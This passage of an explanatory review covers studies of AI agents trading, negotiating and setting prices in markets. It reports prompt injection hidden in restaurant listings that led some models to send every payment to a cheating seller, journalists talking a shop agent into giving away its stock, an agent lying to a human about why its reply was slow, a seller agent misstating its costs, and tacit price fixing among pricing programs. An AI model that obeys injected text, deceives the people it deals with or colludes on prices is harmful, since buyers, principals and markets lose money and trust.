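| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
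| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

In the auctions, full disclosure reduced the gains of nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Erdogan and colleagues explain the results by separating information's role in helping agents find a good trade from its role in helping each agent capture more of the gain.

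Trades in the auctions failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked. If every worthwhile pair formed by the ranking had traded, each model would have achieved more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, with or without the exact numbers, due in large part to the program that did the pairing. With full disclosure, sellers of every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

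For example, if everyone in the invented market submits a truthful price, the $90 bid pairs with the $20 ask and the $70 bid with the $40 ask. Both pairs trade at $55, the third pair does not trade, and the total gain is the full $100.

When everyone can see all six numbers, the $20 and $40 sellers know that their only other rival has a cost of $60, so they can ask $59 without being undercut. The $90 and $70 buyers know that the only other buyer will pay no more than $50, so they bid $51. No bid reaches any ask, and the total gain is zero. If the $90 buyer and the $20 seller, who have the most to lose, act more cautiously and instead bid $65 and ask $45, they trade. The $70 buyer and the $40 seller still fail to trade at $51 and $59, so the market realises $70 of the possible $100.

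The traders could have avoided this failure even with full disclosure. If all four had named the same price between $50 and $60, such as $55, they would have shared the whole $100, and none could have gained by changing only their own price. But sellers prefer $60 and buyers prefer $50, and with sealed prices neither side learns that the other has chosen differently until it is too late to adjust. In Smith's classroom, the $70 buyer would have heard the $59 ask and could have raised the bid.

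The single round therefore probably accounts for a good part of the loss. Experiments with people support this, though not conclusively. In four of Smith's early experiments, double auctions no longer converged reliably once traders could see everyone's values and costs. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, re-examined this kind of market, in which one side receives all the gains at the competitive price. With four buyers, four sellers and repeated trading, prices converged fairly well despite complete information. They departed from the competitive price when individual traders had enough market power to profit by withholding goods. Erdogan and colleagues ran no auctions with people or with several rounds, so their results cannot show how much of the loss comes from the models and how much from the format.

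The loss from full disclosure does not seem to be explained by using copies of one model. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six pairs did 5 to 15 percentage points worse with full disclosure. These included the pairs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with full disclosure when it traded only with copies of itself.

### When exact figures help

In the barter setting, two agents each held a lot of the resource that the other preferred. They exchanged up to eight messages and could swap any quantities. An agent could reduce the combined gain without blocking the deal, by holding out for a swap that was better for itself and much worse for its partner. In one negotiation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that saw only rankings swapped two units for two and achieved the largest possible combined gain. When they saw exact values, one of them obtained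 two units for one, which increased its own gain but cut the combined gain to 75 per cent of the maximum.

That negotiation was not typical of Sonnet 5, whose average rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent with exact values. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had been missing good swaps with rankings alone, and the benefit of finding them probably outweighed the harm from harder bargaining. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already realised more than 97 per cent with rankings alone, as the table shows, so exact values could hardly help them find better swaps and probably mostly helped them bargain harder. In the markets where the second agent had more scope to bargain harder, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and lowered its partner's by 22.5.

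Making the search harder had a similar effect. With ten resources to trade instead of two, full disclosure improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full disclosure in the simple markets, now improved from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent.

The instructions may have contributed to the hard bargaining. They told agents in the barter setting not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and to prefer a better counteroffer if it seemed likely to succeed. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, so these figures are not the best they could do.

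Bargaining over a single item gave a different result again. Every completed deal created the full gain, so gains were lost only when agents failed to agree. When Grok 4.7 agents had six messages, full disclosure raised their rate of agreement from 80 to 100 per cent, which increased total gains. It also made the deals very unequal. Erdogan and colleagues score the division from 0 to 1, where an equal split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Grok 4.7's average among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The researchers count this as worse performance, so their headline figures for bargaining mix fairness with efficiency.

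Greed blocked trades in the auctions but not here, probably because hagglers take turns. The side that moves second sees the price before answering and can still accept a poor deal, whereas a sealed bid can fall below a sealed ask and prevent a trade. With only two messages, one side names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. Sellers run by GPT-5.1 who moved first with full disclosure kept 97.3 per cent of the gain in completed deals, and those who moved second kept 0.4 per cent.

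Another way to use exact values is to give them to a mediator and keep them from the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 of the two-resource markets with four models. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one swap, and both agents had to accept it. Although agents negotiating directly did worse with exact values than with rankings, the mediator came close to the maximum gain using everyone's exact values. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. In a real market it would have to ask for them, which again raises Hurwicz's question of why anyone would answer honestly.

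### Secrecy blocks good trades too

Hiding everyone's limits does not solve the problem. In one of the haggling runs, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of $26.60, and neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered $25. The seller noted privately that this was profitable, but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to $26, the seller refused again, and both ended with nothing.

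Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a self-interested buyer and seller who are free to walk away, unless an outsider subsidises them. The result applies when their valuations are private, independent and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap.

They calculated the loss when both valuations are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. At best, the item changes hands only when the buyer values it at least $25 more than the seller does. The midpoint rule that Erdogan and colleagues used in their auctions achieves this in equilibrium, where the seller asks for two-thirds of their valuation plus $25 and the buyer bids two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33. For example, a seller who values the item at $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33, so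 they don't trade and lose a gain of $20. The rule misses 44 per cent of worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. To secure every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to pay in $16.67 per meeting, which is as much as the trades would create on average.

This limit would not apply if traders were honest, but exaggerating is profitable under the midpoint rule, as it was for Myerson's $0 seller. A principal who wants a good price therefore has little reason to send an honest agent into such a market.

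Competition is a more dependable remedy. The theorem covers one buyer and one seller, but *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites later proofs that the loss from private information shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. In a crowded market, a seller who exaggerates the lowest price they would accept usually loses the sale to another seller. Competition might also restrain agents that can see everyone's limits, but the auctions in *Who Should Know What?* had only six traders, too few to show whether it would.

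## AI agents trading goods on people's behalf

In the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran, each agent received an exact figure for what a good was worth. People rarely have such a figure, so an agent that trades for a real person first has to find out what that person wants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with its own staff in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees in San Francisco.

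Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid each person this amount as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, and could not consult the people they represented during the negotiations. Afterwards people met and handed over the goods.

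The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. They had no set procedure for making offers and did everything in ordinary language. Of the participants, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The number of deals does not show how much of the possible gain from trade the market captured. Most of the more than 500 items the agents listed did not sell, but an unsold item was a failure only if someone else in the office valued it more than its owner did. Checking this would have required Anthropic to know how much each employee valued each item.

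### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed.

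The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained by having Opus. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
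| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a lot, since the average person in the real market took part in about 5.4. Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals, because a buyer who has spent the budget with one seller cannot spend it with another. Giving everyone Opus might therefore bring far fewer than two extra deals each.

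Added together, the two price estimates imply that an Opus agent selling to a Haiku agent got $5.13 more for the same item than a Haiku agent selling to an Opus agent, in a market where the average price was about $20. This difference only moves money between buyer and seller, so it doesn't show whether better agents make a market more efficient. It is also less reliable than the count of deals, which rests on random assignment, because the price estimates cover only items that sold. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

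Part of the advantage seems to come from the opening price. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. In another market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their overall purchases and sales higher in the Opus market and 11 ranked them higher in the Haiku market.

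Anthropic's participants saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Who governs the swarm?* that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, which is true of ordinary markets but not of this case. Eleven people still preferred what the weaker agent had obtained, perhaps because they cared more about which goods they ended up with than about a few dollars. The survey was also small. At least 20 of the 28 respondents would have had to prefer the Opus market for the difference to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect on satisfaction.

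If people cannot tell a good agent from a poor one, they have no reason to switch, so the usual remedy for a poor product fails. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that an economy of AI agents could worsen inequality. Project Deal suggests one way this could happen without anyone complaining, since people with poor agents may not know they are losing out.

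### Whether it helps to ask for a tough negotiator

Some participants wanted a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others told theirs to start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their goods were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage was around $1 and no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was also not a significant difference.

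This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for a ruthless agent may also own different things or want them less. Anthropic notes that this result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt an agent affects its performance.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes a follow-up experiment that allowed a better test. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their Claude agents traded the books on an open trading floor. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, keeping the people and books the same. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

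### What a five-minute chat leaves out

In Project Swap, Anthropic also measured how well each agent represented the person it traded for. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and also ranked ten books by how much they interested them. The agents ranked the same books and agreed with their participants on 61 per cent of pairs.

The average agent put 27 or 28 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. An agent that knew the right order for 22 per cent of the pairs and guessed the rest would do equally well.

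The agents traded well, but in Anthropic's assessment the market fell short, mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter.

Two people each own a book, and each is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the other person prefers. Their agents swap the books if each agent believes that its own person would rather have the other book. Each belief is right 61 per cent of the time. A swap then benefits both people with probability 0.61 × 0.61, or 37 per cent, and leaves both worse off with probability 0.39 × 0.39, or 15 per cent. In the remaining 48 per cent of swaps, one person gains and the other loses. If a person gains as much from a good swap as they lose from a bad one, the agents achieve only 22 per cent of the net gains that perfectly informed agents would.

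These agents make every swap that both would accept, so better bargaining could not help them. The loss in the real market was probably smaller than in the example, because an agent is more likely to recognise a book that its person would love or hate than to tell which of two books the person slightly prefers.

The participants clearly knew what their agents did not, since they could rank the ten books when they saw them. People can use much of what they know about their own tastes to choose between two things in front of them, but they cannot readily state it in advance as a rule. Other facts are easy to state, but nobody thinks to mention them. In Project Deal, for example, an agent judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

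Delegation brings back the problem of having to describe what one knows, which Hayek's market avoids. His can-maker acts on his own knowledge of his business when the price of tin rises. If he used an AI agent, he would have to put that knowledge into words first, and whatever he left out could not affect what the agent bought. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a similar shift in financial markets, where the main obstacle to good market design was once the rationality of traders, then speed, then control over the order of transactions, and is now how many aspects of their preferences participants can report.

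People might have been able to put the missing knowledge into words. The chat lasted only five minutes, and Claude may have asked the wrong questions or drawn poor conclusions from good answers. Asking human readers to rank the books using the same transcripts would help separate these explanations. If they also scored about 61 per cent, the chat itself would probably be the bottleneck. A longer conversation might then help, as might asking people to choose between pairs of real books.

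But telling an agent more can also help the other side. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can draw inferences from what people tell their agents about their preferences and identity. A buyer who explains at length why only one particular bicycle will do helps the agent find it, but may also help the seller set the price. The auctions with full disclosure showed how traders can use such knowledge against each other.

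### Choosing among three hundred restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' wishes were easy to state. Each customer wanted one to three named dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music or outdoor seating, and the customer's agent received the whole list. The agent then had to search listings and talk to the restaurants' own agents to find out which restaurants met the requirements and what they charged. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants. A parallel version replaced the restaurants with building contractors. All the customers and businesses were fictional.

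A customer gained the value of the meal minus its price if the order met every requirement, and lost the whole price otherwise. The meal's value was twice its usual price. If the dishes usually cost $15, a customer paying that price gained $15 from a correct order and lost $15 from a wrong one, while a customer who didn't order stayed at zero.

When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the largest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries, though the leading models still outperformed a simple rule of buying the cheapest meal with the right dishes, regardless of amenities.

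Lengthening the list of search results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this was not its best performance. The scoring makes these falls larger than the error rates behind them. For example, if GPT-5 had filled every order correctly at the usual price with three results, getting 22 per cent of them wrong with a hundred would have been enough to lower gains by 44 per cent. Even so, a longer list should not make a careful shopper do worse.

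Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is agents' tendency to accept the first offer. In a separate test with three offers, agents chose the first to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. In some versions of the test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first offer. If a long list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable restaurants, the first reply is more likely to be a bad one.

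A shopper who always takes the first acceptable offer loses little if the offers are much alike, but the damage to the market could be greater. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business a ten- to thirtyfold advantage, so a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. Competition would then no longer push businesses to serve customers well, which is the main reason for having a market.

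The order in which businesses appeared in the search results, by contrast, made almost no difference to the stronger models. This suggests that they could compare options they saw side by side but did not wait for options that arrived one after another. A market could hold back all offers for a few seconds and deliver them together. Some financial exchanges already do something similar in batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so being slightly faster brings no advantage. Such a rule might make up for a weakness in the traders, as in Gode and Sunder's auctions.

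The models in these tests are all at least a year old, and training could change this kind of behaviour, so the figures may not apply to newer AI shoppers.

### Dishonest sellers and higher stakes

The participants in Project Deal and Project Swap were volunteers who worked for the same company and would meet to hand over the goods, so a seller who lied about an item would have had to face the buyer at work. Their employer ran the market and, in Project Deal, supplied the money. The agents saved participants the effort of searching and haggling, but they did not have to solve the problem of trusting strangers, which is a large part of what makes trade difficult elsewhere.

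*Magentic Marketplace* included sellers who cheated. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented customer reviews or spread alarming stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding text in a listing and disguising it as an instruction to the agent that reads the listing. In one such text, a business claimed that a rival restaurant had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak and that the others were under investigation for fraud.

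Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the cheat. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Differences between agents can therefore matter much more in a hostile market than they did in Project Deal, where they amounted to a few dollars per item, both models came from one company and nobody was trying to deceive them.

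Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anthropic's employees could only have tried this on each other's agents through their own agents, because no human could intervene once trading had begun.

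Larger sums would reduce some risks and increase others. The median item in Project Deal cost $12, so few people had reason to brief their agents at length. Someone buying a car would probably explain more and insist on approving the deal, which would reduce the losses from missing information. But a larger sale also gives the other side more reason to cheat, and the agents themselves were not always truthful. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely blamed it on moving into a new home. The lie did no harm between colleagues, but an agent selling a car could also make up the car's service history.

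## Prices, wages and orders in simulated economies

Hayek argued that prices, such as the price of tin, convey information about changes. AI agents acting as shop owners, employers and suppliers could reproduce this only if they responded to changes in their own businesses in ways that others could notice.

### A busy season in a simulated town

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 AI agents into a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned businesses could set prices and wages. The town had 762 businesses and 3,981 items on its menus. Money could enter or leave only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government, so the researchers could follow every rupee. They accepted 91 of their 98 runs. Most lasted two simulated weeks, and one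 lasted 26.

To see how far a boom would spread, they compared two-week runs with few tourists to separate runs with twelve times as many.

| | Quiet runs | Busy runs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Tourist spending (rupees) | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
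| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs as in the quiet ones, because 50 per cent more businesses made a sale and each of them took in about three times as much. Wages and repricing differed only slightly, and those differences could easily be chance. Wages therefore fell as a share of revenue, from 90 per cent in the quiet runs to 20 per cent in the busy ones.

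Even the rise in revenue had little to do with the agents. Excluding tourist spending, revenue was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones. If the remainder came from residents, they spent about the same amount in both, and tourist spending accounted for nearly all of the increase.

### How sticky human prices are

Economists call prices and wages sticky when they are slow to respond to changing conditions, and those in real economies are sticky too. Nakamura and Steinsson (2008), in *Five Facts about Prices*, found that a typical American consumer price lasted 8 to 11 months, excluding temporary sales. At that rate, about 5 per cent of prices change in any two weeks. In the simulated town only 0.3 per cent did, and at that rate the average price would last about 13 years.

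Much of this gap may arise because most shops in the simulated town had no owner who could change prices. If each owner had one business with a menu of average length, the agents controlled at most about 540 of the 3,981 prices. Around 12 prices changed in a typical run, which is at least 2 per cent of those the agents controlled. The owners may therefore have been only somewhat slower than human shopkeepers to change prices.

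Slow pay reviews do not explain the flat wages very well. Most people's rate of pay changes about once a year, but a resort's total wage bill still rises in high season because its staff work more hours. The simulated wage bill hardly moved. Regmi and colleagues note that no mechanism linked wages to the number of businesses trading or to their takings, so a café could probably serve far more customers without needing more staff.

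The extra tourists also probably caused no shortages. Residents' attempts to buy something failed 13.0 per cent of the time in the quiet runs and 12.8 per cent in the busy ones, so residents apparently had no more trouble getting served when the town was busy. If the town's kitchens never ran short, higher prices would have moved money from tourists to owners without signalling a shortage. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether owners exploit a boom than of Hayek's claim.

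The agents had little reason to exploit it. Galanis and Erdogan and colleagues told their traders to maximise profits or gains, whereas agents in the town had no measure of success or failure. Owners used the price-setting action about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Workers also had little chance to press for a raise, because 97 per cent of invitations to talk failed, mostly owing to a limit on simultaneous conversations. Regmi and colleagues accept that their conclusion would not hold if reminding owners that they could raise wages were enough to make wages follow demand, but they did not test this.

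Firms run by AI agents change their prices when the set-up makes them choose one every day, so AI agents evidently have no general tendency to leave prices alone. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see, and firms risked undercutting one another until they lost money. When each customer compared five firms, the bankruptcy rate stayed above 65 per cent for all three models tested, even with five firms designed to stabilise the market. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms reduced the rate to between 13 and 20 per cent.

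### Windfalls, memory and the choice of model

Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. Thirteen days later the recipients still held 96.7 per cent of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4 per cent of the gift, which was not distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because studies of people often count spending over several months. The agents may also have had little to buy, since the only purchase Regmi and colleagues name is food.

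Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the test was weak. With only six matched pairs of runs, the result could reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold only if all six pairs moved in the same direction.

Replacing the model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome in the comparison. The median agent ended up 23 per cent poorer, and the share of agents who moved between fifths of the wealth ranking rose by 62 per cent. But the failure rate of economic actions more than doubled, so some of the difference may reflect errors in using the software rather than different economic decisions. The researchers reported no wages or menu prices for this comparison, so it does not support their broader suggestion that such a town would concentrate windfalls at firms whichever model ran it.

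Wages might have caught up in a longer boom. The runs of 12 and 26 weeks did not test this, because they all had ordinary numbers of tourists, but they do show that two weeks is a short time in this town, since agents' wealth ranks changed more in the longer runs. The correlation between starting and final ranks was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after twelve and 0.752 in the single run of 26.

All three researchers work for the company Karela Technologies. They have released the data and the analysis code but not the simulation platform, so others can check the analysis but cannot rerun the simulated town with agents instructed to seek profit.

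### How an order grows on its way to the factory

In a supply chain, firms learn about changes in demand mainly from the orders they receive. The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, shows how poorly this can work. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each round, the factory decides how much to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Orders and deliveries take time, and players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. They share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low but cannot talk to each other. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes the usual version, in which customers buy four units a round and then switch to eight.

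A simplified supply chain without delays shows why the swings grow. Suppose each firm wants to hold one week's sales in stock, and customers who bought 100 cases a week start buying 110.

- The retailer orders 110 cases to replace what it sold and 10 to enlarge its stock, a total of 120.
- The wholesaler sees its orders rise by 20 and does the same, ordering 140.
- The distributor sees a rise of 40 and orders 180.
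- The factory sees a rise of 80 and brews 260.

A 10 per cent rise in demand has led to a 160 per cent rise in production. The following week the retailer orders only 110, every firm further up the supply chain decides it now has too much stock, and the factory brews nothing.

This growth in the swings is called the bullwhip effect. Unlike Hayek's tin users, a brewer needs to know whether an order is large because people are drinking more beer or because a wholesaler is refilling a warehouse.

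In an experiment published in 1989, the MIT researcher John Sterman found that when deliveries are delayed, players don't fully count the goods they have ordered but not received, so they order them again. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), AI agents make the same mistake.

### Better agents or better messages

Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, an article for the MIT Media Lab, argues that clever agents fail at coordination as people do, and that better reasoning will not help. The evidence comes partly from a beer game in Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Ripple Effect Protocol*. Customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. In one version, agents sent their neighbours their orders and the reasons for them. In the other, they also said how their orders would change if conditions changed, for instance that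 they would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10 per cent. Software combined these statements into shared figures, such as a target stock level, which guided the next round of orders.

The chain's total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. Chopra puts the cost under a central controller with full information at $2,619. If that figure applies to the same game, the extra messages and the shared stock target together removed about 65 per cent of the avoidable cost, and a central controller might remove the rest. The experiment introduced both changes at once, so the stock target may have contributed as much as the messages.

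The experiment does not support the claim about reasoning, since every agent ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared several models in the beer game and found that the choice of model mattered most. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent. Their best set-up used the small reasoning model Qwen-3 4B, limits on orders and a central coordinator that passed data between the agents. Its costs were up to 80 per cent lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Players in the usual game cannot share data, so some of this advantage may come from better information.

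In Chopra's other game, Fishbanks, agents run six competing companies that fish the same sea. Each company earns more by sending out more boats, until too few fish are left to breed. With or without the extra messages, the agents cut the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200 in the first few rounds. After 35 rounds, 29 fish were left without the messages and 701 with them, and the companies had earned $25,324 without them and $44,100 with them. In an earlier version with 12 companies, the messages delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

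Chopra and colleagues assume that agents report their intentions honestly. This is reasonable in the beer game, where everyone wants the same result. But a fishing company could promise to limit its catch if others limited theirs, and then take the fish they left. This is the same incentive problem that Hurwicz described.

### Newer agents in a disrupted chain

The bullwhip effect still appears in recent models, at least small ones. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had AI agents run four companies in a supply chain where customers bought about 12 units each period. Each agent was scored on its own company's money. The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand in games without a disruption, so 1 means no amplification. The first two rows are simple programs that Amar used for comparison.

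| Who placed the orders | Retailer | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that orders exactly what customers ordered | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A textbook formula with a target stock | 5.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 |

The agents created the swings mostly by ordering in bulk. A typical retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Bulk orders make sense when each delivery has a fixed charge, but these deliveries had none. The swings grew even though the agents often shared their orders, stock and forecasts in public messages. The rule that copied orders did much better, although steady demand suited it. After a lasting rise in sales, it would never order the extra units needed to rebuild its stock.

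The differences between the models are much less certain. Amar repeated some games in which a fire stopped the supplier's production, keeping the model, instructions and customer demand the same. In one repeat, the supplier's figure for GPT-6 Luna rose from 8.0 to 134.2. A slightly different early order can change the rest of the game, so three games per condition are far too few to rank models. Long and colleagues saw the same instability grow from the retailer to the factory. Spending limits reduced it, and training the agents on the performance of the whole chain reduced it more.

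A few badly timed orders can bankrupt a business with limited cash. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) begin with a simulated supply chain of businesses run by AI agents, and report that ordinary coordination failures could push a business into loss and that bankruptcies were common. How often simulated firms fail also depends on how much cash and credit they start with, so the number of bankruptcies is hard to interpret without a comparison to the same firms under a simple ordering rule. Amar made that comparison for earnings. In five of six cases, the chain earned less with AI agents than with either of the two ordering programs, even though the agents met at least 94 per cent of customer demand in every game.

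## Price fixing among AI sellers

The agents in the beer game lost money because they coordinated too little, but too much coordination among sellers can also damage a market. The price of tin is a good guide for can-makers because a mine that charges far more than its costs loses customers to a rival. If all the mines keep the price high together, can-makers switch to substitutes even though tin is plentiful. If someone then finds a cheaper way to mine tin, the price may hardly fall, because no mine has to cut it to keep its customers.

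### When a high price can last

Economists analyse this problem with the Bertrand game, in which n sellers offer identical goods that cost each of them the same to supply. The sellers set their prices simultaneously, and all the customers buy from the cheapest, dividing equally if there is a tie. If the sellers meet only once, a rival can undercut any price above cost by a penny and take every customer, so two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost.

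Repetition changes this. Let π be the profit that a monopolist would make in each round, so that n sellers who all charge the monopoly price earn π/n each. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit, meaning that £1 in the next round is worth £δ now. Suppose that everyone charges the monopoly price until somebody undercuts it, and that they all charge cost from then on. The profits of a seller who never undercuts are worth

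π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller who charges a penny less takes almost the whole of π once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price up is therefore at least as profitable if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Suppose the monopoly profit is £240 a round. If three sellers fix the price, each earns £80. A seller who undercuts the others gains an extra £160 now but loses £80 in every later round, so price fixing lasts only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. With eight sellers, each earns £30. Undercutting then gains a seller an extra £210 now and loses it £30 in every later round, so δ must be at least 7/8.

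For sellers who change their prices every day, the next round's profit is only a day away, so δ is close to 1 and even eight sellers can easily meet the condition. Noticing a price cut may be harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for two sellers that the required δ rises if a rival may miss the cut. In the Bertrand game, if the others detect a cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ). If they miss half of all cuts, the minimum δ is 0.8 for three sellers and about 0.93 for eight.

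Prices may not rise even when the condition is met, because charging cost in every round is also an equilibrium. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome sellers will reach, since the theory identifies only those they could sustain, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

### From learning programs to language models

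Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment, using two programs that learned by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price. Unlike in Bertrand's model, a seller who charged slightly more than its rival lost only some of its customers. With a unit cost of $1, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and later returned to high prices.

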